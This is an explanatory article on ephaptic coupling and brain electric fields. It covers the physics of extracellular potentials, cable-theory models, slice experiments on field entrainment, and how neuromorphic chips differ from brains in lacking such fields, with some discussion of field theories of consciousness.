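# Ephaptic coupling, brain electromagnetic fields and neuromorphic hardware

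## What brain fields and neuromorphic chips are

Ephaptic coupling is the effect that active nerve cells have on one another through the electric field they produce, without any specialised contact between them. Currents from active cells spread through the surrounding salty fluid and create small voltage differences within it, which shift the voltage across the membranes of other cells. Physiologists have known of the effect since the 1940s, but researchers still dispute how much it contributes to the working of a healthy brain.

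Neuromorphic hardware is computing equipment with circuits that imitate nerve cells and the connections between them. Its artificial neurons normally affect each other through wires or digital messages, and engineers try to keep out stray electrical influences. A machine can therefore copy much of a brain's wiring without having anything like the brain's electromagnetic field. Whether the missing field matters to what the machine can do, or to whether it could be conscious, depends partly on how neurons work and partly on which theory of consciousness is right.

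### Neurons and the voltages around them

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a thin membrane that keeps different concentrations of charged atoms (ions) inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises by about 20 millivolts, it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open in a chain reaction, and the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon. Smaller changes fade without triggering a spike. But a neuron already close to threshold may fire slightly earlier or later because of an input far too weak to make a resting neuron fire, and most claims about ephaptic coupling depend on that sensitivity.

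Neurons communicate mostly at chemical synapses. When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the terminal releases molecules that cross a very narrow gap and open channels in the next cell's membrane, and current flows through them. Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, tiny channels that directly join the interiors of two cells. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012) point out in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* that current through a gap junction never enters the fluid outside the cells. Chemical synapses and gap junctions both connect two particular cells.

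All the cells share the fluid outside them. It fills less than a fifth of the volume of brain tissue, according to the paper on the simulation program *LFPy*, but it conducts well. Current that enters a neuron at one place has to leave it at another, so an active neuron drives current through the fluid in loops. The extracellular potential is the voltage at a point in the fluid relative to a distant reference. The electric field is the rate at which that potential changes with distance, measured in volts per metre or, equivalently, millivolts per millimetre, a more natural unit for tissue. The potential and the field at each point are the sums of contributions from all the surrounding currents.

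Volume conduction is the spread of current through tissue. The shape and conductivity of the tissues determine how the current spreads, according to *Multi-Scale Neural Sources of EEG* (Nunez, Nunez and Srinivasan, 2019). Synaptic connections between neurons affect this spread only by determining which cells are active.

Most of what neuroscientists know about these potentials comes from two kinds of recording. A fine electrode in the tissue records the local field potential (LFP), the slow part of the extracellular potential. Nunez and colleagues estimate that it mostly reflects synaptic activity within 0.1 to 1 millimetre of the tip. (The name is misleading, since the LFP is a potential and not a field. Buzsáki and colleagues call the term "a regrettable malapropism" but keep it because it is familiar.) Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), and each electrode averages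 over tissue containing roughly 100 million to a billion neurons.

A single cell contributes very little to the LFP or the EEG. In *Electric Brain Signals*, Halnes, Ness and colleagues simulated one large neuron from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, as it received synaptic input and fired. The membrane voltage swung by tens of millivolts. Close outside the cell, the spike measured around 100 microvolts, and the cell's contribution to the LFP was below one microvolt. Its contribution to the EEG was about a tenth of a nanovolt, hundreds of millions of times smaller than the swing in membrane voltage. An EEG of a few microvolts therefore requires a great many neurons to be active in step.

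### How the field reaches other neurons

A neuron's membrane voltage is the difference in electric potential between the inside and outside of the cell, so it changes when the potential outside changes, even if no synapse is active. This effect is called ephaptic coupling. It is small because potentials in the fluid around neurons differ from place to place by far less than a millivolt, and a millivolt is only about a hundredth of the voltage across a membrane. The *LFPy* paper concludes that neighbouring cells are typically electrically decoupled.

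Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, give the usual conversion, in which a field of one volt per metre shifts the membrane voltage by 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts. That is at most one per cent of the distance from rest to threshold. The claim under debate is that ordinary brain fields bias the timing of spikes in neurons that synapses have already brought close to firing. Nobody in this literature thinks that these fields make resting neurons fire. *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* reports that, in slices of rat cortex, membrane changes of less than half a millivolt could strongly entrain spikes, locking them to a phase of the field's rhythm.

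The number of active cells matters as much as their sensitivity. Buzsáki and colleagues think it unlikely that one neuron's spikes greatly affect its neighbours in this way, because the spikes are brief and the surrounding fluid conducts too well. An effect is more likely when many neurons are active together, because their combined contributions can produce steep differences in potential.

Researchers use the word "ephaptic" in more than one sense. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, credit the word to the physiologist Angelique Arvanitaki, who studied how activity in one axon affected another lying against it. Some current work still concerns such close pairs. Measurements and a model in *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* indicate that a spike expels a small discharge when it reaches the end of an axon,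 which can excite or inhibit a cell right beside it. Ruffini and colleagues instead study fields that whole populations of neurons build up over millimetres or more. *Calcium Dynamics in Astrocyte-Neuron Communication from Intracellular to Extracellular Signaling* uses the term more loosely to include changes in ion concentration outside the cells. Those changes can alter how easily a neuron fires, but they are a separate mechanism, so "ephaptic coupling" here means only the effect of the electric field.

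### Quasi-static and radiated fields

The brain's electromagnetic fields are quasi-static, meaning that the field at each moment has almost exactly the form that the currents at that moment would produce if they were steady. When the currents stop, the field disappears. A radio antenna, by contrast, emits waves that carry energy away and keep travelling after the transmitter stops. The brain emits a negligible amount of energy this way.

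This requires the tissue to be much smaller than the wavelength at the frequency in question or, equivalently, an electromagnetic disturbance to cross the tissue in far less time than the currents take to change. In *Quasistatic approximation in neuromodulation*, Wang, Peterchev and colleagues (2024) explain this condition for fields that doctors and experimenters apply from outside, which contain much higher frequencies than the brain's own. Even at 100 kilohertz, a thousand times the usual upper limit for brain rhythms, the wavelength in neural tissue is on the order of ten metres.

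*A formalism for the long-distance magnetic field generated by populations of neurons* (García Rodríguez and Destexhe, 2021) does this calculation for the brain. It uses a top frequency *f* of 100 hertz, a distance of 0.1 metres and measured electrical properties of grey matter, which give a travel time *t* of about a microsecond. The quantity (2π*f* × *t*)², which has to be far below 1, is then about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The paper derives the magnetic field, but the travel time is the same for the electric field.

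*Testing the Brain Wave Hypothesis* (2024) notes that a radiated wave at 40 hertz would be about 8,000 kilometres long, so nothing could confine it to a head. That figure assumes the speed of light in empty space. With the value García Rodríguez and Destexhe use for grey matter, the wavelength falls to about 2.4 kilometres, still more than ten thousand times the width of a brain. The 2024 paper also describes brain fields as "a passive and instant consequence" of neural activity. They are instant for practical purposes, but researchers who study ephaptic coupling dispute that they are passive.

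Some researchers dispute the quasi-static approximation, but over its neglect of capacitance, the tissue's ability to store charge, and not over whether the brain emits radio waves. *Imaging of brain electric field networks with spatially resolved EEG* rejects the approximation for this reason and proposes that capacitance gives rise to slow waves along tissue boundaries. It still agrees that there are effectively no electromagnetic wave propagation effects in the brain. Wang and colleagues, who defend no particular theory of brain waves, also regard the neglect of capacitance as the weakest of the usual assumptions.

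Changes in the brain's electromagnetic field spread across the brain almost at once. In this sense, Ruffini and colleagues and Hunt and MacIver are right to describe fields as travelling at the speed of light or of electromagnetic radiation. But a neuron on the far side does not necessarily receive a useful signal, because the field weakens with distance and a membrane takes milliseconds to charge. "Brain waves" are rhythms of neural activity. Some travel across the cortex as one group of neurons after another becomes active, in some cases at only about 0.1 metres per second.

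### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses. The engineer Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology began the field in the 1980s with analog circuits, whose continuously varying currents and voltages behave somewhat like those in a neuron. Many later chips are fully digital and store each neuron's membrane voltage as a number in memory. Mixed-signal chips combine analog neurons with digital communication.

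The basic cycle is much the same in all of these chips. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, and when the total crosses a threshold it emits a spike and resets. Usually the chip sends the spike as a short digital message containing the neuron's address. A router looks up that address in a table of connections and delivers the message to the listed targets. Each target then adds a stored amount, the weight of the synapse, to its own total.

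A neuron's position on the chip has almost no effect on the signal it receives. Any neuron listed in the table receives the full weight, though a distant one may receive it slightly late, and an unlisted neuron receives nothing even if it is adjacent to the sender. In brain tissue there is no table, and the strength of the field depends on distance and on which way the cells point.

Chips have electric fields, since every charged wire has one. A signal on one wire can disturb its neighbour through stray capacitance, shared supply lines or the silicon underneath. Engineers call this crosstalk and treat it as a fault. Digital circuits are designed so that a small disturbance does not turn a zero into a one. Some hardware instead lets signals spread through a grid of resistors, places devices in a conducting liquid, or uses living neurons, which have their own fluid and fields.

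### Why the field might matter

On some views of consciousness, a machine with the right wiring but no field would lack something essential. Field theories of consciousness identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field or with patterns in it. Hunt and MacIver, who favour this approach, write that the field "may be the actual substrate of our conscious experience". Another view holds that whole-brain dynamic patterns are central. These are rhythms and waves of activity over large parts of the brain, and the view treats them as physical processes, not only as computations. On this view, the field is one aspect of the activity that matters.

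Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, which consists of what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, a silicon system with the same causal organisation as a brain would have the same mental states.

Evidence that fields affect neurons does not settle the disagreement between functionalists and field theorists. If ephaptic coupling is strong, a functionalist could accept it as part of the brain's causal organisation and ask engineers to reproduce its effects, either with extra connections or by calculating the field in software. A field theorist would answer that this reproduces the field's effects without the field itself. Weak coupling would be awkward for field theorists but not for functionalists, because field theorists would have to explain how experience in the field could influence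 what a person says about it.

### Four tests for field-level coupling

Comparing brains with machines is easier with a more exact term than "brain-like field". Here, "field-level coupling" means coupling that passes the four tests below. These are working criteria, not an established standard, and none of them is a test for consciousness.

1. Influence passes through a shared medium, and geometry sets its strength. Brain tissue passes, by ordinary volume conduction. A routed message fails, because its strength comes from a stored weight.
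2. The contributions of many units add up in the medium. Brain tissue passes this too. The discharge from one axon ending onto the cell beside it does not, even though it is ephaptic.
3. The sum acts back on the units that made it. An EEG amplifier receives a sum over millions of neurons and returns nothing to them, so recording is not enough. In the brain, this test turns on whether endogenous fields, those the tissue makes itself, measurably change membrane voltage or spike timing.
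4. The function of the system depends on that feedback. Buzsáki and colleagues compare the alternative to the heartbeat, "a useful diagnostic epiphenomenon": a doctor can learn a lot from the sound, but the sound does not pump blood.

The fourth is the hardest to apply. A clean experiment would remove or alter the field's effect on neurons, leave synapses and gap junctions unchanged, and look for a change in what the system can do. Engineers can often do this on a chip or in a simulation. In a living brain, the currents that carry synaptic signals also produce the field, so no one can simply switch off the field and keep the signals.

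## How neurons produce electric fields and how the fields act back

When an excitatory synapse opens channels on a dendrite, one of the branches where a neuron receives most of its input, positive ions flow into the cell from the surrounding fluid. The place where the fluid loses this current is called a sink. Charge cannot build up inside the cell, so an equal current leaves through other parts of the membrane, called sources, and flows back through the fluid to the sink.

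### The potential around one cell

Tissue resists current, so current flows through it only where the potential differs from place to place. In the simplest case, a current *I* enters the fluid at a single point and spreads equally in all directions. *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* (2020) starts from the fact that the whole current must cross every sphere around that point. A sphere of radius *r* has an area of 4π*r*², so the current through each unit of area is *I*/(4π*r*²). Dividing this by the tissue's conductivity, *σ*, gives the electric field. Summing the field inwards from a great distance gives the potential:

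*V* = *I* / (4π*σr*)

With a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a common value for grey matter, a current of one nanoampere produces a potential of about 5 microvolts and a field of about 0.1 volts per metre at a distance of 50 micrometres. At half a millimetre, the potential is a tenth as large and the field a hundredth.

A whole neuron has even less effect at a distance, because its sinks and sources carry equal and opposite currents. Far from the cell the two contributions nearly cancel and leave the potential of a dipole, a sink and a source separated by a distance *d*:

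*V* = *Id* cos *θ* / (4π*σr*²)

Here *θ* is the angle between the cell's axis and the direction to the measuring point, and *r* must be much larger than *d*. Doubling the distance cuts a dipole's potential to a quarter and its field to an eighth. If the sink and source are half a millimetre apart, the potential five millimetres away along the axis is a tenth of what the source alone would produce.

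### Adding up many cells

A field of one volt per metre therefore requires many cells whose contributions don't cancel. The first factor is the shape of the cells. Pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, have a long apical dendrite that runs towards the brain's surface. A synaptic current near its tip may return to the fluid hundreds of micrometres away, which makes a strong dipole. Other neurons have dendrites pointing in all directions, and if synapses on all sides are active together, their currents cancel outside the cell. Buzsáki and colleagues note that this cancellation is rarely complete, so even these cells usually make a small dipole.

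A rough calculation shows how many cells it takes to produce a field of one volt per metre. Suppose pyramidal cells stand side by side in a broad, flat sheet, and each draws in one nanoampere near the top and releases it near the bottom. Between those levels, the current runs straight through the sheet, and the field equals the current per unit area divided by the conductivity. A field of one volt per metre requires 300 nanoamperes per square millimetre, or 300 cells per square millimetre acting in the same direction at the same time. The cortex has tens of thousands of neurons under each square millimetre, so only a small minority would have to act together. If the cells drove current up or down at random, the total would grow only with the square root of their number, and the same typical field would take about 90,000 cells per square millimetre.

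Ruffini and colleagues set up their model using dipole strengths measured in the human cortex, which are 0.16 to 0.77 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre. If the sinks and sources are a millimetre apart, the same reasoning gives about 0.5 to 2.6 volts per metre inside the sheet. The field is much weaker outside it. In their simulation of a fold in the cortex, the field was about ten times stronger in the wall containing the active patch than in the facing wall, one to three millimetres away. The review *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* gives a higher figure, about 4 volts per metre, for the theta rhythm, a slow oscillation in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

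Aligned neurons must also be active at the same time to produce a large field. Buzsáki and colleagues give the example of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the neurons form an almost perfectly regular array but normally produce very small fields. They attribute this to the cerebellum's local computations, which do not need large numbers of cells to act together. When input from elsewhere synchronises the cells, large potentials appear. Poor alignment can also weaken the field. The cell bodies of the human hippocampus lie at staggered depths, so currents leaving some cell bodies cancel currents entering the dendrites of neighbouring cells. In rats, the cell bodies form only a few neat rows, and the potentials are larger.

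### Why the magnetic field plays no part

The same currents also produce a magnetic field, but it has almost no influence on neurons. A steady magnetic field does not polarise a membrane, while a changing one induces an electric field. *Electrodiffusion Models of Axon and Extracellular Space Using the Poisson-Nernst-Planck Equations* (2019) explains that models omit this induced field because it is orders of magnitude smaller than the electric field from the currents themselves.

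The brain's magnetic field outside the skull is usually 10 to 1,000 femtotesla, according to Buzsáki and colleagues. If a field of 1,000 femtotesla filled a region 10 centimetres in radius and oscillated 100 times a second, it would induce an electric field of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ volts per metre at the region's edge, which is about thirty billion times weaker than one volt per metre. Even if the magnetic field were thousands of times stronger inside the tissue, the electric field it induced would be too weak to affect a neuron.

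### How the field changes a membrane's voltage

The potential outside a neuron affects the cell only when it differs from one part of the cell to another. If it rises by the same amount all around the cell, the potential inside rises with it and the membrane voltage stays the same.

The inside of a neuron conducts current along its length, which tends to even out the potential there. Currents from many other cells keep the potential outside uneven. *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields* (Goldwyn and Rinzel, 2015) gives the limiting case of a cell so compact that its interior has a single potential. The change in membrane voltage at any point is then the average outside potential along the cell minus the outside potential at that point. If the outside potential is uniform, the change is zero. In a field of one volt per metre along a cell one millimetre long, the outside potential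 differs by one millivolt between the ends. The membrane voltage shifts up by half a millivolt at one end, shifts down by half a millivolt at the other, and does not change in the middle.

Membrane voltage shifts less in most real cells because current leaks through the membrane along the way, but the pattern is similar. In the pyramidal cell model of *Differential polarization of cortical pyramidal neuron dendrites through weak extracellular fields*, a steady field shifted the voltage of the apical dendrite one way and that of the cell body the other, so a field does not simply excite or inhibit a whole neuron. The largest shift was at the dendrite's far tip.

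For a long, straight fibre in a uniform field *E*, Ruffini and colleagues use the approximation

Δ*V* = *λE* cos *θ*

where *θ* is now the angle between the field and the fibre, and *λ* is a length that expresses how sensitive the cell is. The usual conversion for pyramidal cell bodies, 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts for each volt per metre, corresponds to a *λ* of 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. In slices of rat hippocampus, the average was 0.12 millivolts for a field along the cell's axis, and a field across the axis did not measurably polarise the cell body. *Multi-scale model of axonal and dendritic polarization by transcranial direct current stimulation* found the same dependence on the cosine of the angle in detailed models of pyramidal cells, but much less consistent behaviour in interneurons, the mostly inhibitory cells with shorter branches.

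Neurons that produce strong fields also respond strongly to them. Dahle, Einevoll and Ness (2026), in *Cell-type dependence of effects from transcranial electric brain stimulation*, showed this with a reciprocity theorem from physics. They injected current into the cell body of a model neuron and calculated the resulting dipole. The size of that dipole predicted how much an external field would shift the cell body's voltage. Both effects require an asymmetric cell. An idealised neuron with identical dendrites above and below its cell body produces no dipole when current enters there, and a uniform field does not change its cell body's voltage.

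A model neuron without length cannot respond to a field in this way either. According to *Effects of Extracellular Resistance on Neuronal Sensitivity Under Weak Alternating Electric Field*, a model needs at least two compartments, such as a cell body and an apical dendrite, to include the effect. Many large network simulations represent each neuron as a single point and so leave out this effect.

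### How a small shift moves a spike

Suppose synaptic input is raising a neuron's voltage steadily towards threshold when a field shifts it slightly. The change in spike time is the shift in voltage divided by the rate of the rise:

Δ*t* = Δ*V* / (rate of rise)

An electric field makes a neuron spike earlier if it raises the membrane voltage where spikes start, and later if it lowers that voltage. If the voltage is climbing at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, a shift of 0.2 millivolts moves the spike by 2 milliseconds. At 1 millivolt per millisecond, the same shift moves the spike by only 0.2 milliseconds. Recordings from hippocampal neurons fit this relation.

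Two milliseconds is 8 per cent of a cycle at 40 hertz. A field that oscillates with the rhythm advances some spikes and delays others, so they cluster around one phase. This entrainment can happen without the neuron firing more often. Simulations in *The Effect of Spatially Inhomogeneous Extracellular Electric Fields on Neurons* (2010) suggest that the effect could be large in the hippocampus. Fields like those of theta rhythms and sharp waves, which are brief bursts of activity across many hippocampal cells, strongly affected the timing of the model neurons' spikes.

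A field-induced change of 0.2 millivolts would be hard to see in any one cell. According to the review of transcranial stimulation, it is about the size of the random fluctuations that a cortical pyramidal cell generates internally, 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts, and far below the background of synaptic activity in a living brain. But the internal noise is independent from cell to cell, while the field pushes a whole group of aligned cells in the same direction at the same time. Averaged over 100 cells, independent noise of 0.3 millivolts falls to 0.03 millivolts, and the shared change of 0.2 millivolts remains. Averaging is less effective against synaptic background, because neighbouring cells share many of their inputs and the shared part does not average out.

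### A model that closes the loop

Modellers usually calculate extracellular potentials by simulating the neurons as if the potential outside them were zero, then computing the potential that their currents would produce. *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* justifies this simplification on the grounds that extracellular potentials are small compared with the membrane voltage. The method cannot be used to test ephaptic coupling because it leaves out any effect of these potentials on the neurons.

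Goldwyn and Rinzel put the feedback back in by extending cable theory. Cable theory treats a dendrite as a leaky electrical cable, in which current flows along the inside and escapes through the membrane. With the membrane voltage *V*ₘ measured from its resting value, and the outside potential *V*ₑ included, the equation is:

*c*ₘ ∂*V*ₘ/∂*t* = −*V*ₘ/*r*ₘ + (1/*r*ᵢ) ∂²*V*ₘ/∂*x*² + (1/*r*ᵢ) ∂²*V*ₑ/∂*x*² + input current

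The left side is the current that charges the membrane, where *c*ₘ is the membrane's capacitance. The terms on the right are the leak through the membrane's resistance *r*ₘ, the current along the inside of the cable, which has resistance *r*ᵢ, and the contribution of the outside potential *V*ₑ, which modellers call the ephaptic current. This last term depends on the curvature of *V*ₑ along the cable. In a uniform field, *V*ₑ has no curvature and the term is zero, but the field still polarises the cell because current cannot flow out of the cable's sealed ends and has to cross the membrane near them.

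A second equation determines *V*ₑ from the cells' own currents. Goldwyn and Rinzel simplify it by imagining *N* identical, parallel cells that all receive the same input, so that the return current runs straight along the bundle. The strength of the feedback then depends on one number, *κ* = *Nr*ₑ/*r*ᵢ, where *r*ₑ is the resistance of the shared path outside the cells. It can also be written as

*κ* = *ρδ* / (1 − *δ*)

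Here *ρ* is the resistivity outside the cells divided by the resistivity inside them, and the packing density, *δ*, is the fraction of the bundle's cross-section that the cells occupy. Ordinary cable theory corresponds to *κ* = 0. Models of cortex typically use values of *ρ* between about 1 and 4. Because circles leave gaps when packed together, *δ* can reach only about 0.9 for a very large number of uniform round cables and about 0.8 for a bundle of fewer than 100. For these values of *ρ* and for *δ* up to 0.8, *κ* is above 1 over more than half of the combined range and reaches about 16.

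With *κ* at 1, an input that raised the voltage of the cables by about 12 millivolts produced potentials of about 2 millivolts outside them. Goldwyn and Rinzel then added one more cable to the bundle and gave it no input. Its membrane voltage rose by about 2.5 millivolts near the site of the others' input and fell by about 1 millivolt further along. The rise and fall were about 12 and 5 times the 0.2 millivolts in the timing example, but the simulated cells were perfectly aligned and synchronized.

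The medial superior olive, a cluster of neurons in the auditory brainstem, comes unusually close to that arrangement. Its neurons help an animal locate sounds by comparing their arrival times at the two ears. Each neuron has one dendrite for input from each ear and fires most when the two inputs coincide. The neurons are roughly parallel, sound drives them in close synchrony, and electrodes there record potentials on the scale of millivolts. Goldwyn and Rinzel used gerbil anatomy to estimate packing densities of 0.7 around the cell bodies and 0.038 around the dendrites. With *ρ* at 3, *κ* is about 7 at the cell bodies and 0.12 at the dendrites.

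They simulated a 200-hertz tone and added a test neuron able to fire spikes. The field raised the voltage of its dendrites by about 1.5 millivolts and lowered that of its cell body by about 0.5 millivolts. The effect on its firing depended on where along the cell its spikes began:

| | No coupling | Spikes start beside the cell body | Spikes start about 100 µm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed for a spike | baseline | about 10% more | about 10% less |
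| Firing rate with random input | 20 per second | about 18.6 per second | about 21.7 per second |
| Firing rate with coincident input from both ears | 166 per second | 159 per second | 174 per second |

Even when the cell's own input was random, the field also entrained its spikes to the 200-hertz rhythm. Coupling hardly changed the range of time differences to which the neuron responded, so it affected the strength of the neuron's coincidence signal more than its precision.

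These effects come from a model designed to make coupling prominent, and some of its parameters are uncertain. To Goldwyn and Rinzel's knowledge, nobody had measured the resistivity outside the cells in this part of the brain, so they used a value from models of cortex. They also knew of no thorough study of where the axons lie, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. They call the result a proof of principle and do not claim to have found a function for the coupling. Still, the field suppressed firing in the model when spikes started beside the cell body, which shows that feedback from the field need not reinforce the activity that produced it.

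### What makes the coupling stronger

Tighter packing raises *κ* steeply, because *κ* depends on the ratio of the space the cells fill to the space left over. *κ* equals *ρ* when cells fill half of the cross-section, and is nine times *ρ* when they fill nine-tenths. Tightly packed cells leave a narrower path for the return current, so driving the same current takes a larger potential difference.

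Higher resistivity outside the cells also raises the potential, since the potential around a source is inversely proportional to conductivity. Buzsáki and colleagues think this helps explain why local field potentials are larger in mice than in rats. Smaller brains have smaller and more densely packed pyramidal cells, which lowers the conductivity of the tissue. In larger brains, folding squeezes dendrites together on the concave side of a bend and raises the current density there.

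Ephaptic coupling also depends on the cells' electrical length. In Goldwyn and Rinzel's model, electrically short cells, in which voltage spreads easily from end to end, produced larger extracellular potentials and were more sensitive to them. Coupling would therefore be stronger in a population of such cells.

Slow rhythms favour coupling partly because more neurons can join in during a long cycle, which makes their combined field larger. Membranes also store charge, so at high frequencies current leaves through the membrane close to where it entered instead of travelling along the dendrite. This shortens the dipole and, by reciprocity, makes the cell less sensitive to fields. Dahle and colleagues compared two simplified neurons with the same proportions but different lengths. Between 10 and 1,000 hertz, the long neuron's dipole shrank by a factor of 670 and the short one's by a factor of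 2.5. In a field of one volt per metre, the membrane voltage of their detailed model of a large pyramidal cell shifted by about 0.2 millivolts at 1 hertz and by less than 0.01 millivolts at 1,000 hertz.

Pyramidal cells therefore lose their greater sensitivity to fields as the frequency rises. Across 1,035 model neurons, Dahle and colleagues found that inhibitory cells responded more than pyramidal cells, on average, above about 60 hertz. Faster rhythms may thus act partly through inhibitory neurons, though they shift the voltage of these neurons less than slow rhythms shift that of pyramidal cells.

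## Experiments on ephaptic coupling in cells and brain slices

Experimenters can separate the effects of the brain's field from those of the synaptic currents that produce it in two ways. The easier way is to apply an external field, which lets them choose its strength and timing and block the synapses without losing the field. If neurons respond, they are sensitive to a field of that strength, but the tissue may never produce such a field at the right place and time. The harder way is to rely on the tissue's own (endogenous) field and block every other route by which one group of cells could influence another. A response is then much better evidence that ephaptic coupling happens naturally, as long as nothing else carries the signal between the groups. The usual alternatives are potassium ions, which active neurons release, and glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter.

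Most of the experiments use brain slices, pieces of living tissue a few tenths of a millimetre thick that survive for hours in artificial cerebrospinal fluid. In a slice, an experimenter can see a single neuron, surround it with electrodes, block its synapses with drugs or cut the tissue in two.

### Pairs and bundles of axons

In 1940, Bernard Katz and Otto Schmitt isolated two parallel fibres from a limb nerve of the shore crab, *Carcinus maenas*. As *A mathematical model of ephaptic interactions in neuronal fiber pathways* recounts, an impulse in one fibre slightly changed the excitability of the other without making it fire. When both fibres carried impulses at once, the impulses sped up or slowed down and sometimes fell into step, depending on their relative timing at the start. The interaction grew when Katz and Schmitt raised the resistance of the space around the fibres, as would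 be expected if the fibres' own electric fields caused it. A slow build-up of ions could not easily explain an interaction that depended on the relative timing of single impulses.

Two years later, Angelique Arvanitaki showed that a spike in one giant axon from a cephalopod (the group that includes squid and cuttlefish) could trigger a spike in another laid against it. Faber and Pereda (2018), in *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons*, stress that the contacts in her work were artificial and the stimulus unnaturally strong.

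In the mammalian olfactory nerve, uninsulated axons run in bundles only nanometres apart. A mathematical model in *Experimental and theoretical probe on mechano- and chemosensory integration* predicts that a spike in one axon can set off spikes in all the others in its bundle. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* (2026) concerns touch fibres in the spinal cord, where thick axons of similar build run together and may be more prone to this crosstalk than the mixed fibres of a peripheral nerve. According to *Inhibition among olfactory receptor neurons*, the stabbing facial pain of trigeminal neuralgia may come partly from signals jumping between axons that have lost their insulation.

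All of these cases depend on very close contact, unlike the population fields at issue in the cortex.

### Single neurons in an applied field

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Costas Anastassiou, Rodrigo Perin and colleagues measured how a weak electric field affects individual cortical neurons. They took slices from rats about two weeks old and used up to 12 glass pipettes at a time, each able to stimulate or record. One pipette passed an alternating current 50 to 150 micrometres from the cell body of a large pyramidal neuron. Another recorded the potential inside the cell, and several more recorded the potential outside, usually including one within 15 micrometres of the cell body. Earlier experimenters had typically used a single electrode outside the cell, at least 50 micrometres away, so they could only estimate the potential right beside the membrane.

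The applied fields averaged between 0.7 and 5.9 volts per metre at the cell body, roughly the range that brains produce. A field of about 3 volts per metre made the membrane voltage oscillate by 0.16 millivolts at 1 hertz and by 0.14 millivolts at 100 hertz. That is about 0.05 millivolts for each volt per metre, half or less of the usual figure, which comes from uniform fields. The field from a nearby pipette fades along the length of the cell.

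The experimenters injected a steady current into 25 cells, which made them fire two to four times a second. The field changed the timing of the spikes but not their number. The paper measures this by treating each spike as an arrow of length 1 that points to the phase of the field at which it occurred, then averaging the arrows. The average has a length of 0 if the spikes fall evenly around the cycle and 1 if they all fall at the same phase. At 1 hertz, the length rose from 0.046 in the weakest field to 0.145 in the strongest. If firing varied smoothly over the cycle, spikes would be about 1.2 times as common at the best phase as at the worst in the weakest field, and about 1.8 times as common in the strongest. The abstract's phrase "strongly entrain" is fair given how small the membrane shift was, but most spikes were not tied to a narrow part of the cycle.

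Slow fields entrained spikes much more effectively than fast ones. At 1 hertz, a field of 0.74 volts per metre was enough for statistically significant entrainment, while at 30 hertz it took 5.58 volts per metre. The shift in membrane voltage barely declined between those frequencies, so the loss of effectiveness must have come in the step from a small voltage change to a change in spike time. A slow field has longer to act on a neuron drifting towards threshold.

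The controls in this experiment are good. Drugs blocked the receptors for the main excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. Gap junctions are rare between such cells at that age, and the experimenters found none of the small, characteristic blips that these junctions leave in a recording. The membrane followed the field at up to 100 hertz, which is much too fast for drifting ion concentrations to explain. When the experimenters recorded from four neurons within about 100 micrometres of one another, a 1-hertz field drew the spikes of all four towards the same phase, although no synapses were working.

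The paper concludes that the brain's own activity can affect neurons through field effects. But the field in the experiment came from a pipette, so the results support only the claim that neurons are sensitive to fields, not that the brain's own activity produces fields that can affect them. The blockers also removed the synaptic background that a field would have to compete with in a living brain, and a neuron driven by a smooth injected current is about as easy for a field to influence as any.

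### A field that follows the tissue's own activity

A network of neurons can be more sensitive to an electric field than any single neuron in it. In *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) applied fields to slices of ferret visual cortex and left the synapses working. These slices spontaneously produce a slow oscillation like that of deep sleep, in which most of the neurons fire together for a while (an Up state) and then fall silent (a Down state).

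Constant fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up the rhythm by shortening the Down states, according to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*. Alternating fields at the rhythm's own frequency made the Up states more regular. Ruffini and colleagues give 0.5 volts per metre as the threshold for effects in this study. Fröhlich and McCormick replayed fields with waveforms recorded in living animals, and these strengthened the rhythm too. They explained the results with a computer model in which a weak polarisation acts on many connected neurons at once, and each neuron that fires a little early helps push its neighbours towards their firing threshold.

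*Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* (Fröhlich and Schmidt, 2013) describes in detail the most discussed part of the study, a feedback test. A computer measured the slice's firing from moment to moment and adjusted the applied field in response. Positive feedback pushed neurons towards threshold when the slice was active, as the slice's own field was thought to do, and the Up states became more regular. With negative feedback, the applied field had the opposite polarity, and the intervals between Up states became more variable.

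The negative feedback result does not quite establish that the slice's own field contributes to synchrony, although Fröhlich and Schmidt draw that conclusion. The neuroscientist Ole Paulsen, who was not involved, agreed with them, telling Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* that the negative feedback was the important part for this reason. But an applied field that pushed against every burst of activity would probably disturb the rhythm even in a slice whose own field had no effect on its neurons. The test would isolate the effect of the slice's own field only if the applied field cancelled that field at each neuron and did nothing more, and a uniform field computed from the firing rate cannot do that.

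The test shows that cortical networks are sensitive to a field that rises and falls with their own activity, at strengths like those in a sleeping ferret, and that the effect depends on the field's polarity. If the natural field acts on neurons as the applied one did, it should make the slow rhythm steadier. Another outside scientist, Joseph Francis, told Scientific American that researchers still had to find out how relevant the effect is to normal functioning.

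### Activity that crosses a cut

Researchers can cut the tissue to study its own field without applying another. In 2019, Chia-Chu Chiang, Dominique Durand and colleagues reported slow waves of activity that travelled along slices of hippocampus and could continue beyond a complete cut. Hunt and MacIver give the widest gap as 400 micrometres and call the result unambiguous proof that ephaptic coupling alone can transmit meaningful information.

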